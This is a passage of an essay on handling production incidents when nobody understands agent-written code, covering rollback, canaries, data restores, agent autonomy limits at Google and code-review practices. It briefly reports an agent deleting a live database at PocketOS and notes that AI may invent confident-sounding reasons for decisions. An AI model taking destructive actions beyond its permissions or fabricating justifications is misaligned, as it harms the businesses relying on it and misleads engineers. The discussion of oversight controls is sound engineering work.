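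*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022) examined hundreds of severe incidents in a large Microsoft cloud service. According to *how to fight production incidents* (2023), a set of slides on the study, bugs in code or configuration caused about 40% of the incidents, but engineers ended nearly 80% without fixing either. They rolled back a release in 22.4% of cases. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that code bugs caused 21.5% of severe incidents in Microsoft's AI services, while code changes ended only 7.6%. Nearly a fifth of the incidents ended without anyone intervening. Engineers can often end an incident without repairing the fault, then, but in some of these cases they may have known what the fault was. The study of AI services also left out incidents with no documented cause.

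*dear researchers* (2026) points out that engineers act on much weaker evidence during an incident than when debugging. They will undo a change simply because it came shortly before the trouble. The shop's engineer undid Thursday's payment page for this reason. The page turned out not to be the cause, but she lost little by trying.

### Undoing a release or switching off a feature

To undo a release, a team needs an earlier version that still runs and works with the current data and surrounding services. Mace writes that far too many teams believe they have one and discover during an outage that they don't. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of incident responses, calls rollback a blunt tool because it may remove more than the faulty change. Rollback also leaves stored data unchanged. If the web shop had undone Tuesday's release, gift-card customers would have paid the right delivery charge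 from then on, but the orders already in the database would have stayed wrong.

Rollback works best when a defect surfaces quickly, but in Foresight-SWE the median defect surfaced after 88 days. A team that merges ten changes a day would have merged 880 more by then, and some would depend on the faulty one. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect rollback to cause problems much sooner when agents submit dozens of changes in quick succession, because returning to the last good version could also remove security patches and unrelated fixes. One of their remedies is "fix-forward", in which an agent writes and releases a small patch for the fault. This doesn't help when neither agents nor people can explain the failure, because somebody has to know what to patch.

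Their other remedy is the feature flag, a setting that turns one piece of code on or off while the system runs. It leaves the other 880 changes in place, but a developer must have added the flag and kept the old code working, and somebody has to suspect the right feature. Agents can help identify that feature even when they can't find the defect. An engineer who knows only that the fault is somewhere in the shop's cache can switch the cache off, even though she doesn't know enough to repair it.

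Copes, in *Mitigate and roll back safely*, recommends the smallest action that is easy to undo, which usually means trying a feature flag before a rollback and a rollback before a restart. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, wants every pull request to include a plan for recognising a bad change after release and backing it out. A team without such a plan may have to rely on luck. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes how Google narrowly avoided a major outage because an engineer unplugged a desktop computer before a dangerous change could spread from it.

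### Moving traffic, restarting and running with less

Moving traffic elsewhere helps when a fault affects only some sites and the others have spare capacity. If five sites each run at 70% of capacity, closing one raises the remaining four to 87.5%, but closing two would require 117% from the other three. The other sites also have to stay free of the fault. Mace gives the example of moving traffic away from a faulty new release and seeing the same errors 30 minutes later, when the next site receives that release.

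A restart clears what a program has built up in memory, so it can cure a slow memory leak or a stuck lock that nobody has found. But it can interrupt work in progress, and restarting many programs at once can cause a second failure. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) notes that engineers often need to move traffic away or adjust capacity before restarting. In June 2025 a fault crashed part of Google Cloud around the world. Cyber Security News reports that Google identified the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty code within 40. But in one large region, the restarting programs all contacted the same database and overwhelmed it, which delayed recovery there.

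A restart may also destroy the evidence. If the web shop's cache was in the checkout program's memory, a restart would have erased the German charges that Norwegian shoppers were seeing. With two bundle carts a minute, the cache would soon have filled again and the refusals would have returned. The team can preserve the evidence by saving a copy of the memory first, or by taking one faulty server out of use and leaving it running while the others restart. Both options require tools or spare capacity set up in advance.

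In a reduced mode, the service keeps its essential functions and gives up others. For example, the shop could stop showing recommended products, calculate every delivery charge from scratch, or let customers browse without buying. Somebody has to decide in advance what the business can do without, then build and test the switch. Mace warns that inventing such a mode during an outage always goes badly. A reduced mode also restores service only if it happens to avoid the fault. Calculating every delivery charge from scratch would have ended Friday's refusals, but hiding the recommendations would not have helped.

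### Restoring data

Suppose the cache had caused the shop to charge some gift-card customers the wrong amount for 88 days. A backup from before the release contains no wrong charges, but restoring it in full would erase all 88,000 orders taken since then, most of them correct. To correct only the wrong orders, the team has to identify them, which requires either the missing diagnosis or an independent record of what each customer should have paid.

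A full restore is much more useful after a sudden loss than after gradual damage. Google's *Data Integrity* describes how Gmail lost a significant amount of user data in February 2011. Engineers had rehearsed this kind of recovery many times, and they restored more than 99% of the data from tape within the time they had estimated. In a study of 19 recoveries at Google, the hardest cases involved gradual corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks or months after the faulty release. By then other programs may have copied the bad data, and changes to the code or the data format may have made the old backups ineffective. Keeping several synchronised copies of a database doesn't solve this, because each copy receives the same mistake. Gmail runs regular checks for contradictions in its stored data, which catch such faults within 24 hours.

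Backups also need protection from whatever destroyed the data. An agent that can delete a live database, as one did at PocketOS, should have no access to the backups. Hall recommends a separate approval and a rehearsed recovery for any release that changes stored data.

### Rewriting the component

When nobody can find the fault in a component, the team may be tempted to replace it, since agents can write a new one with little effort. The team needs a specification, tests or recorded examples of what the old component did, and the replacement may lose any behavior these leave out. Suppose the old checkout rounds Norwegian totals to whole kroner because the warehouse's invoicing program rejects decimals, and nobody wrote this down. The new checkout passes every test but charges the exact amount, so the invoicing program rejects totals with decimals and the warehouse stops shipping to Norway.

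A team can look for such losses by sending copies of live requests to the new version and comparing its answers with the old version's before discarding them. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls this traffic teeing and warns that the two versions can still affect each other, for example through a shared cache. The team also has to prevent the copied orders from charging customers twice. When the answers differ, somebody has to decide which is right, but a difference may reveal the original fault. If the fault was outside the component, perhaps in a tariff file that both versions read, the rewrite won't fix it.

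### What a gradual release can catch

The team can first send a small share of traffic to any new version, in what engineers call a canary release. Fewer people are affected if the version is faulty, but the team also has fewer chances to notice the fault.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to a new version that fails on one request in 10,000. The expected number of failures is one a day, and the chance of at least one is

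1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

More than a third of days will have no failures. The chance of at least one failure reaches 95% after three days. At full traffic, the same fault would break about 100 requests a day.

Even if the failure occurs, the team may not notice it. Suppose 0.1% of requests fail for ordinary reasons, such as lost connections. The new version will then have about ten ordinary failures a day, and chance typically moves that number by about three, so an eleventh failure won't stand out. After *d* days there will be about *d* extra failures, while chance typically moves the total by about √(10*d*). The extra failures don't reach twice that amount until day 40.

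The overall error rate can hide a large fault in a version that receives little traffic. In Google's example, a version that fails on 20% of its requests and receives 5% of the traffic raises the overall rate by only one percentage point, so Google advises measuring each version separately. Separate measurement makes a 20% failure rate obvious, but if ten in 10,000 requests already fail, an eleventh failure goes unnoticed unless its error message is new and somebody reads it. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* therefore treats a release to 1% of traffic as a test for obvious harm.

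Keleher, in *You're already running canary servers*, suggests a stricter test, such as 50,000 successful requests with no server errors. The faulty version would pass less than 1% of the time. But a version without the fault would almost never pass either, because 50 ordinary failures are expected in 50,000 requests, so the test suits only services where such errors are very rare.

A silent failure doesn't appear in the error count, because the software reports success. More traffic won't reveal it, so the team needs a separate check on the results, like the web shop's nightly comparison of money received with goods shipped.

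The calculation also assumes that the fault is equally likely on every request. The web shop's cache returned wrong charges more often when it was busy. If 1% of Friday's bundle carts had gone to the new version with a cache of its own, only 17% of them would have received a charge calculated for somebody else, compared with 95% at full traffic. Other faults occur only after a particular event. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the code behind the Google Cloud outage had passed a region-by-region release because it would run only after a certain kind of policy change. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that the change that eventually triggered it contained blank fields and reached every region within seconds.

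### Whether to run an agent's unverified repair

During an incident, an agent may propose a repair that nobody has time to verify. The choice between trying it and waiting for a person depends on whether the team can undo the repair, how much of the system it can affect, and how much harm each minute of delay causes.

Let *c* be the cost of the failure per minute, *W* the number of minutes until a person can take over, and *H* the additional harm if the repair is wrong. If the repair is right with probability *p* and works at once, trying it saves *cW* with that probability and costs *H* otherwise. It is worth trying when

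*p* > *H* / (*H* + *cW*)

Suppose a failure costs the web shop €20 a minute and the on-call engineer needs 30 minutes to reach a computer, so waiting costs €600. The agent proposes switching off the cache. If it is wrong, the shop loses perhaps €50 because pages load slowly for a while, so the repair is worth trying if it has more than an 8% chance of being right. If the agent instead proposes rebuilding the orders table, and a mistake could destroy €50,000 worth of records, it would have to be right more than 98.8% of the time. No agent in RCAtlas came close to that accuracy, even at naming the faulty component. Incidents that people have already failed to explain are probably harder than those in the benchmark.

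The formula depends on an accurate estimate of *H*, which varies with circumstances. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) points out that a restart can corrupt work in progress, and that undoing a release on a healthy server can reduce capacity just as demand rises. The reversal may also fail, and some effects, such as an email sent to every customer, can't be reversed. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing recovery in advance and identifying irreversible effects before the agent can cause them.

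Several designs build these limits into the harness. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which handles security incidents, takes only reversible actions on its own and must write a script to reverse each one. It counts ending a user's session as reversible because access can be restored, though the user may lose unsaved work. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) separates actions that have a well-tested rollback from riskier ones, such as changes to a database's structure. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) treats the agent's repair as untrusted code. Its system runs the repair in a copy of production, predicts how far the effects could spread, and blocks the repair unless confidence that it can be undone passes a threshold that operators set. If nobody can reproduce the failure in the copy, the trial can reveal side effects but can't show that the repair works.

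*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* reports that no action by the system's agents spread further than predicted, and that the system automatically reversed "a small percentage" of these actions. These results are encouraging, but they come from the system's own developers and are too vague to estimate *p* or *H*.

If the fault is corrupting data, waiting may leave the team with more records to correct. The team can stop the corruption without relying on the agent. Google advises that freezing the system may be better than letting the damage continue, and the shop could stop accepting orders until somebody has looked at the problem.

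### Google's rules for its own agents

Google has published rules for what its agents may do in production. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, from 0, where people do everything, to 4, where the system plans and carries out a whole series of steps. Google's incident agent, AI Operator, works at level 2 for critical operations, where it prepares a mitigation that an engineer must approve. For minor incidents it works at level 3, where it acts alone within set limits. Agents gain more autonomy only after their proposals match expert-verified answers often enough. To count as a match, a proposed rollback must name the exact program and version.

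AI Operator can't run commands on production directly, so it sends requests to Actus, a separate control system with a list of permitted tools for actions such as moving traffic or adding capacity. Actus simulates the action, confirms that it concerns an open incident, and checks for other actions under way. If the risk looks too high, Actus lowers the request from level 3 to level 2 and asks an engineer for approval. The same action can go ahead at a quiet hour but need approval during a regional peak. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses all agents' actions at once. Google gives agents their own identities and grants permissions only when needed, whereas Amazon's Kiro reportedly had its operator's permissions.

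These rules limit what a wrong diagnosis can break, but they offer less protection when a wrong repair appears to work. After acting, AI Operator waits for a set time and finishes if the alert has cleared. At the web shop, shortening the cache's storage time would have cleared the alert, so an agent following this rule would have stopped there and left the defect in place. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but not how often its mitigations were wrong or how often the same failure returned.

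### When service returns and the cause is still unknown

A quiet period is weak evidence that an unexplained fault is gone. If a fault causes failures at random about once a month, 37% of months will pass without one even if nobody changes anything, and the chance of three quiet months in a row is 5%.

Google's troubleshooting chapter says that engineers can often find only probable causes in live systems. The team should then label the cause unknown or probable in its written review, and record which action ended the failure and what evidence it saved. That gives the next on-call engineer something to try, and keeps them from mistaking a guess for a diagnosis.

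The organisation also has to decide what to do with the component. Running it unchanged is reasonable if its failures are easy to notice and do little harm, and there is a tested way to end them. For example, if a list of recommended products freezes once a month and recovers after a restart, the problem isn't worth weeks of investigation.

If a recurrence could do more harm, the team can isolate the component by giving it its own servers, preventing it from writing to shared data, or checking its results before anyone relies on them. The web shop could keep its cache and recalculate the total for gift-card orders too. Isolation often requires no change to the faulty code. Perhaps partly for this reason, *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) found that changes after incidents at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, were 4.6 times as likely as other changes to target server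 configuration. But the finding covers incidents in general, and teams may also change configuration because the configuration itself caused the failure.

Retiring the component makes the most sense when it can fail silently and handles something valuable, because the team can't count on noticing the next failure. The shop could remove the cache and accept a slower cart. A bank can't switch off its only payment program until it has a replacement, which brings all the risks of a rewrite.

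The team can't rely on a general rule about releases to make this decision. In Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, each service has an error budget, the amount of failure it may have in a period. A target of 99.99% availability allows 4.3 minutes of complete failure in 30 days. Once a service exceeds its budget, the team stops releasing changes, except urgent security fixes and repairs for the cause of the errors. If nobody knows the cause, the team can't repair it, but releases can still resume when the budget resets the next month, with the fault still there.

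## Practices that keep human understanding of a system

A team that understands its system will need fewer of these workarounds. Most of the practices that preserve understanding, including code review, named owners and failure drills, are older than coding agents. Each produces evidence that people understand the system, such as an approval or a written explanation. Agents make that evidence less reliable because they can write the explanations and produce more changes than anyone can read before approving them.

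### Review as a test of understanding

Many of the practitioners whose articles Tavantzis and colleagues collected want code reviewers to check that the submitter understands a change, as well as that the change is correct. Before the change is merged, the submitter explains what it does when all goes well, how it could fail, and why they chose this approach. One suggestion is that the agent quiz developers and block their changes until they can answer. Tavantzis and colleagues advise reviewers to treat a missing explanation as a gap to close before merging rather than a reason to reject the change.

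Asking an engineer to predict a failure is a better test than asking them to describe the code, because anyone can read code aloud without understanding it. At the web shop, the reviewer could have asked when the cache might return a wrong charge. An engineer who had thought about it might have mentioned a change in tariffs and then wondered what else the charge depends on, while one who had only asked for a faster checkout would have had no answer.

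There is better evidence that teams need such a test than that it works. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those asked, 24% said that at least half the time they came across authors who could not explain or justify a change. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 49% said this happened more often and 26% said less often.

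Yet 47% said that written descriptions of changes lacked necessary context less often than before, while 20% said this happened more often. Descriptions seem to have improved while submitters became less able to answer questions. A team that accepts written answers may therefore be testing the agent instead of the submitter, so it should ask submitters about important changes in conversation, without the agent's help.

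If the web shop's five engineers merge ten changes a day and two people spend ten minutes discussing each, the discussions take 200 minutes, or 8% of the team's working day. Checking a sample takes less time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for companies that build the most advanced AI models. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, and the people responsible explain its design and behaviour without AI. No one has to understand everything, as long as each key aspect is understood by at least one of them. If they can't explain the work, they stop developing it and hold back any release that depends on it until they can. A small company could adapt this by auditing one randomly chosen merged change a week.

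So far this is a proposal. Its best support is a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, cited in the paper, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. Engineers might likewise prepare better if they knew somebody could question them.

A test of understanding becomes a formality if the questions never change, because submitters can get the answers from the agent beforehand. Pressure to merge quickly has a similar effect. One person interviewed by Newman and colleagues said of coworkers in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Tavantzis and colleagues warn against using comprehension scores to judge individuals, which would give engineers a reason to hide what they don't know.

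The most popular remedy in Newman and colleagues' survey was for submitters to review their own changes before asking anyone else, which 27% ranked among the two most helpful strategies. Submitters who do this by running an AI reviewer may save their colleagues time, but the AI review doesn't show that they understand the change.

### Senior approval and what merge rates can show

After the outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. The newspaper later issued corrections, so this rule is best treated as unconfirmed. The peer review that Amazon itself announced after the Cost Explorer outage concerns access to production, not who wrote the code or how senior the reviewer is.

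Requiring senior approval means a more experienced engineer reads each change, but the submitter still doesn't have to understand it. It also creates a queue. If a senior engineer approves two changes a day from each of four colleagues and spends half an hour on each, approvals take half her day. If agents double her colleagues' output, approvals will take her whole day unless she reads faster.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports how code review changed at a company under this kind of pressure. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 802 developers studied, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests by April 2026 as in early 2025. The share that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat,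 and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the number of pull requests tripled. On those figures, for every 11 pull requests that went without human review before, about 99 did afterward.

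The stable rates are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If human reviewers had been stopping many disastrous changes, engineers should have had to undo more changes once people reviewed fewer of them. He et al. draw the same conclusion, but add that these rates don't capture incidents or maintainability problems. The company they studied also had unusually favourable conditions, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

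Neither rate is a good measure of understanding. The web shop's cache would count as a success on both, because the shop merged it and later repaired it with a small fix instead of undoing it. A team that no longer understands its code may even undo fewer changes, because it can't tell which one caused a problem. He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes by the same author within 14 days of a merge and found that they were no more common after AI-written changes, but the median defect in Foresight-SWE took 88 days to surface. To measure understanding, researchers would have to question people, for example by asking the submitters of a sample of changes, a month later, what would happen if a particular line were different.

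Studies of open-source projects show that reviewers scrutinize changes unevenly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects approved AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those from people. Both can be true if reviewers let some changes through unread and discuss others at length. One practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) expects review to become "performative" when a team produces more changes than its reviewers can evaluate, unless the team adds an automated first pass.

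### Owners and records of intent

A component's named owner can explain it, reviews changes to it, and takes the on-call engineer's calls about it. Some practitioners rotate ownership to share that knowledge. The evidence for both practices is mostly practitioners' advice, but the workload is easy to estimate. If the web shop's software has grown to 40 parts and each part has two owners, each of the five engineers must understand 16 parts, four times as many as when the shop had 20 parts with one owner each. The shop probably can't manage that for every part, so it has to choose which parts to cover this way.

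Code ownership is a formality if it is only a name in a file. Tavantzis and colleagues' review suggests checking every quarter whether two engineers can explain each frequently changed file that agents wrote. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 30% of respondents had narrowed the part of the code they review, and they rated this among the most helpful ways to manage their attention. Narrowing probably makes each review better, but fewer people then learn about each component. The quarterly check could expose this side effect of heavy review loads.

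Owners leave and forget, so teams also write down their intentions. A useful record is short and contains what the code can't show:

```
Delivery-charge cache
Purpose:  the cart page is slow because it recalculates the charge
Assumes:  the charge depends only on what is in the cart
Rejected: storing charges for an hour, because tariffs change
          every 15 minutes
```

Anyone at the web shop who knew about Norwegian tariffs could have seen that the assumption was false without reading any of the 400 lines. Rejected alternatives are worth recording because a later engineer or agent may otherwise try them again.

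In the survey, 26% of respondents ranked more context about the author's intent and decisions as one of the two most helpful strategies. One engineering manager asks his team to submit each change with a plan explaining the design and the reasons for it. But no study cited here has tested whether such records help anyone diagnose a failure in agent-written code. Naur's second team misunderstood the compiler even though they had full documentation.

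Records also need upkeep. An AI tool misled an Amazon engineer by drawing on an old wiki page, and one of Newman and colleagues' interviewees found that agents treated recorded decisions as stricter than anyone had intended. Recording reasons becomes a formality when somebody asks an agent to supply them afterwards. A practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review warns that AI may "invent a confident-sounding reason", which is worse than recording no reason because the next engineer will believe it. The person who makes a decision should therefore record the reason at the time, or write "no reason known".

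### Smaller pieces and simpler code

A large system is easier to understand if people can study one part without reading the rest. This requires modules with fixed interfaces, whose agreed inputs and outputs stay the same when the code inside is rewritten. Some practitioners write the interface themselves and let the agent write the implementation. If an engineer at the web shop had specified that the function for looking up stored charges takes a cart and a country, the agent would have had a strong hint to store each charge under both. A reviewer would also have had a clear reason to question code that never used the country.

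Someone has to think through an interface before knowing exactly what the code will need, and changing it later affects every part that uses it. Interfaces also don't contain every failure. The lock contention at Microsoft arose from hardware, traffic and a waiting queue, none of which would appear in an interface's list of inputs and outputs.

Small changes help for the same reason as small modules. One practitioner never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. Of the reviewers surveyed, 47% said that the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time. A size limit is easy to enforce, but a submitter can get around it by splitting one 2,000-line change into ten. Each reviewer then approves a piece that makes sense on its own without seeing how the pieces work together.

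Simpler code may help too. Among the 27 students who used an agent in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, those with fewer lines of JavaScript understood their programs better. Surprisingly, so did those whose code had a smaller proportion of comments, perhaps because there was less to read. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it doesn't show that shortening a program improves understanding. Students who already knew more may have guided the agent towards simpler code, and a shorter program leaves less to remember in a quiz. Still, asking an agent for the simplest version that works has little downside, provided that the agent doesn't remove error handling to save lines.

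### Thinking while the agent works

How people ask for code may affect what they learn from it. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who pasted the task's requirements into their prompts averaged 65% on questions about their code, while those who translated the requirements into specific code elements averaged 74%. The two groups had scored similarly on an earlier test of web programming. Translating a requirement forces a person to decide roughly how the program should work. But only nine students translated requirements, and nearly everyone pasted them at some point, so the groups overlap.

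Practitioners recommend several habits based on the same idea. An engineer can write down what she thinks is causing an error before she shows it to the agent, or type in the agent's suggestions by hand. She can also have the agent work in small steps and check each one against the specification before letting the agent continue. At the web shop, she might have stopped the agent after it stored its first charge, then tried the cart herself from both countries.

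These habits reduce the speed that made the agent attractive, so people under pressure will drop them. Most people will also start approving without looking if a tool prompts them for approval 50 times an hour, so it is better to pause for review only at the few points where the agent has made a decision that would be hard to change later.

Tools can also show how the parts of a change connect. Some of the people Newman and colleagues interviewed used AI to organize a change by which pieces of code call or depend on others. A map of the web shop's change would show that the country goes into the delivery calculation but not into the cache, which is easy to miss when the two are hundreds of lines apart. Newman and colleagues also suggest showing which lines an agent wrote and which a person worked on, so that reviewers can see where nobody has looked.

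They warn, however, that directing reviewers' attention can make them worse at finding defects on their own. An agent that draws the map may also misread the program. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents can struggle to understand code. A map that ordinary software derives from the code or from recorded traces would be safer, but no one has yet tested whether such maps improve diagnosis.

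### A drill without the agent

A team can find out whether it could diagnose a failure without its agent by staging one. The web shop might run this drill once a month:

1. An organiser, who won't take part in the investigation, picks a fault in code that an agent wrote. Here, the checkout will reserve a shopper's items for three minutes instead of 30, so people who pay slowly find that their items have gone.
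2. The organiser makes the change in a copy of the system that has invented customers, simulated traffic and the usual telemetry. They give it a date several weeks old and place it among other changes, so that undoing the newest release doesn't end the drill. They also write down the fault and its expected symptoms in a sealed note.
3. The on-call engineer receives only the alert. For 90 minutes she may use the logs, the code, the documentation and her colleagues, but no AI tool.
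4. An observer records when she stops the harm, when she names a cause, which explanations she rejects, and everything she looks for and can't find. She succeeds only if she can point to the faulty setting and predict what will happen when she corrects it.
5. The team opens the note, fixes whatever was missing, and tries a different fault with another engineer next time.

Suppose the engineer suspects the connection to the warehouse and runs out of time. The observer's notes show that the log records "item unavailable" without a reason, and that nobody had written down that reservations expire. Both gaps are easy to fix and would have slowed an agent too. The organiser can then give the same fault to the agent. Over several drills, the team learns how often the agent and the engineers fail on the same problem.

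A monthly drill that occupies two people for four hours each takes 96 hours a year, plus the work of maintaining a realistic copy of the system. The success rate is a rough measure at best. A team that finds the cause in nine of 12 drills has a success rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 95%. The list of missing information is more useful than the score. Drills stop being a real test when engineers know the date, recognise the organiser's favourite faults, or practise only failures that the written procedures already cover.

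The evidence for drills in software is mainly examples. Google's engineers had rehearsed before they recovered Gmail's lost data, although they might have succeeded with less practice. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes empty checks that only a deliberate failure revealed.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested what pilots lose when automation does the work. The study put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. This suggests that on-call engineers should practise diagnosis itself, not just the commands for restarting a server. The study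 was small, which limits the comparison. An aircraft's design also changes far less than a company's software, so engineers have to keep learning the system as well as practising diagnosis.

### Where full understanding is worth its cost

No team can apply all these practices to everything its agents write, but teams can decide where to apply them by considering how much harm a failure would do and how easily they could reverse it.

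Suppose an engineer needs 60 hours a year, at €80 an hour, to understand a web shop's checkout thoroughly. That costs €4,800. If a checkout failure costs the shop €20 a minute and her knowledge shortens five failures a year by an hour each, it saves €6,000, more than it costs. For the list of recommended products, where a failure costs perhaps €1 a minute, the same knowledge would save only €300. Her knowledge of the checkout also saves much less if the shop can end most failures there within minutes by switching off a feature, so a tested way to undo a change can be a cheaper investment than understanding it.

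This calculation works poorly for irreversible damage. If a program deletes customers' records or sends money to the wrong accounts, even a fast diagnosis comes too late, so somebody has to understand the code before release. One practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review lists authentication, payments, data deletion and database migrations (changes to how a database is organised) as areas where people should keep especially strong ownership. Others accept a shallow understanding of prototypes they will soon discard. Code that can fail without raising an error should also be a high priority for human understanding, even if each mistake is small, because the harm adds up until somebody notices.

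The team should also consider what else a component can damage. A recommendations feature that shares a database with the checkout could overload that database, so the feature isn't harmless until the shop separates the two. Prototypes also become critical when customers start to rely on them, so the list of critical components needs an owner and a date for its next review.

### The case for verification instead

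Some companies reject most of these practices. StrongDM, a software company whose agents develop code with little human involvement, tells the agents that humans must not review it, according to Newman and colleagues. On this view, people's time is better spent on tests, formal proofs and better agents. Reading the code did not reveal the web shop's defect, but a test could try thousands of carts, each with addresses in every country, and compare the stored charge with a fresh calculation. The test might take half an hour to write, and it would run on every later change, even when reviewers are tired or have left the company.

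A formal proof is a logical argument, checked by a computer, that a program meets a stated requirement for every possible input, not just those that somebody tried. The web shop could require that, for every cart *c* and country *k*, the charge from the cache equals the charge that the tariff program calculated for *c* and *k* at some time in the last ten minutes. The faulty cache does not meet this requirement, so a sound checker could not accept a proof that it does. Proofs have taken so much expert work that few companies used them, but agents that can write them would reduce that work.

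Results from He and colleagues give this view some support, since the company's coarse measures of quality held steady when it replaced much of its human review with automated review. Better agents are not yet easing reviewers' workload, though. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because the most overloaded developers are the most likely to use it.

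Deciding what to verify is the harder part of verification. A proof that the cache returns the right charge doesn't show whether requests will queue behind a lock, as they did at Microsoft, unless somebody also states a requirement about speed. If the engineer who writes the requirement forgets that delivery depends on the country, the checker will approve the faulty cache. Somebody still has to know what the shop promised its customers, even though proofs and thorough tests reduce how much code people have to read.

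When a team must choose between writing tests and having people study the system, tests are usually the better use of time for components whose correct behaviour somebody can state precisely. Human understanding is more useful where the requirements are unwritten or disputed, or where the parts interact in ways nobody thought to specify. An agent working from the code and tests is also least able to explain failures in these cases.
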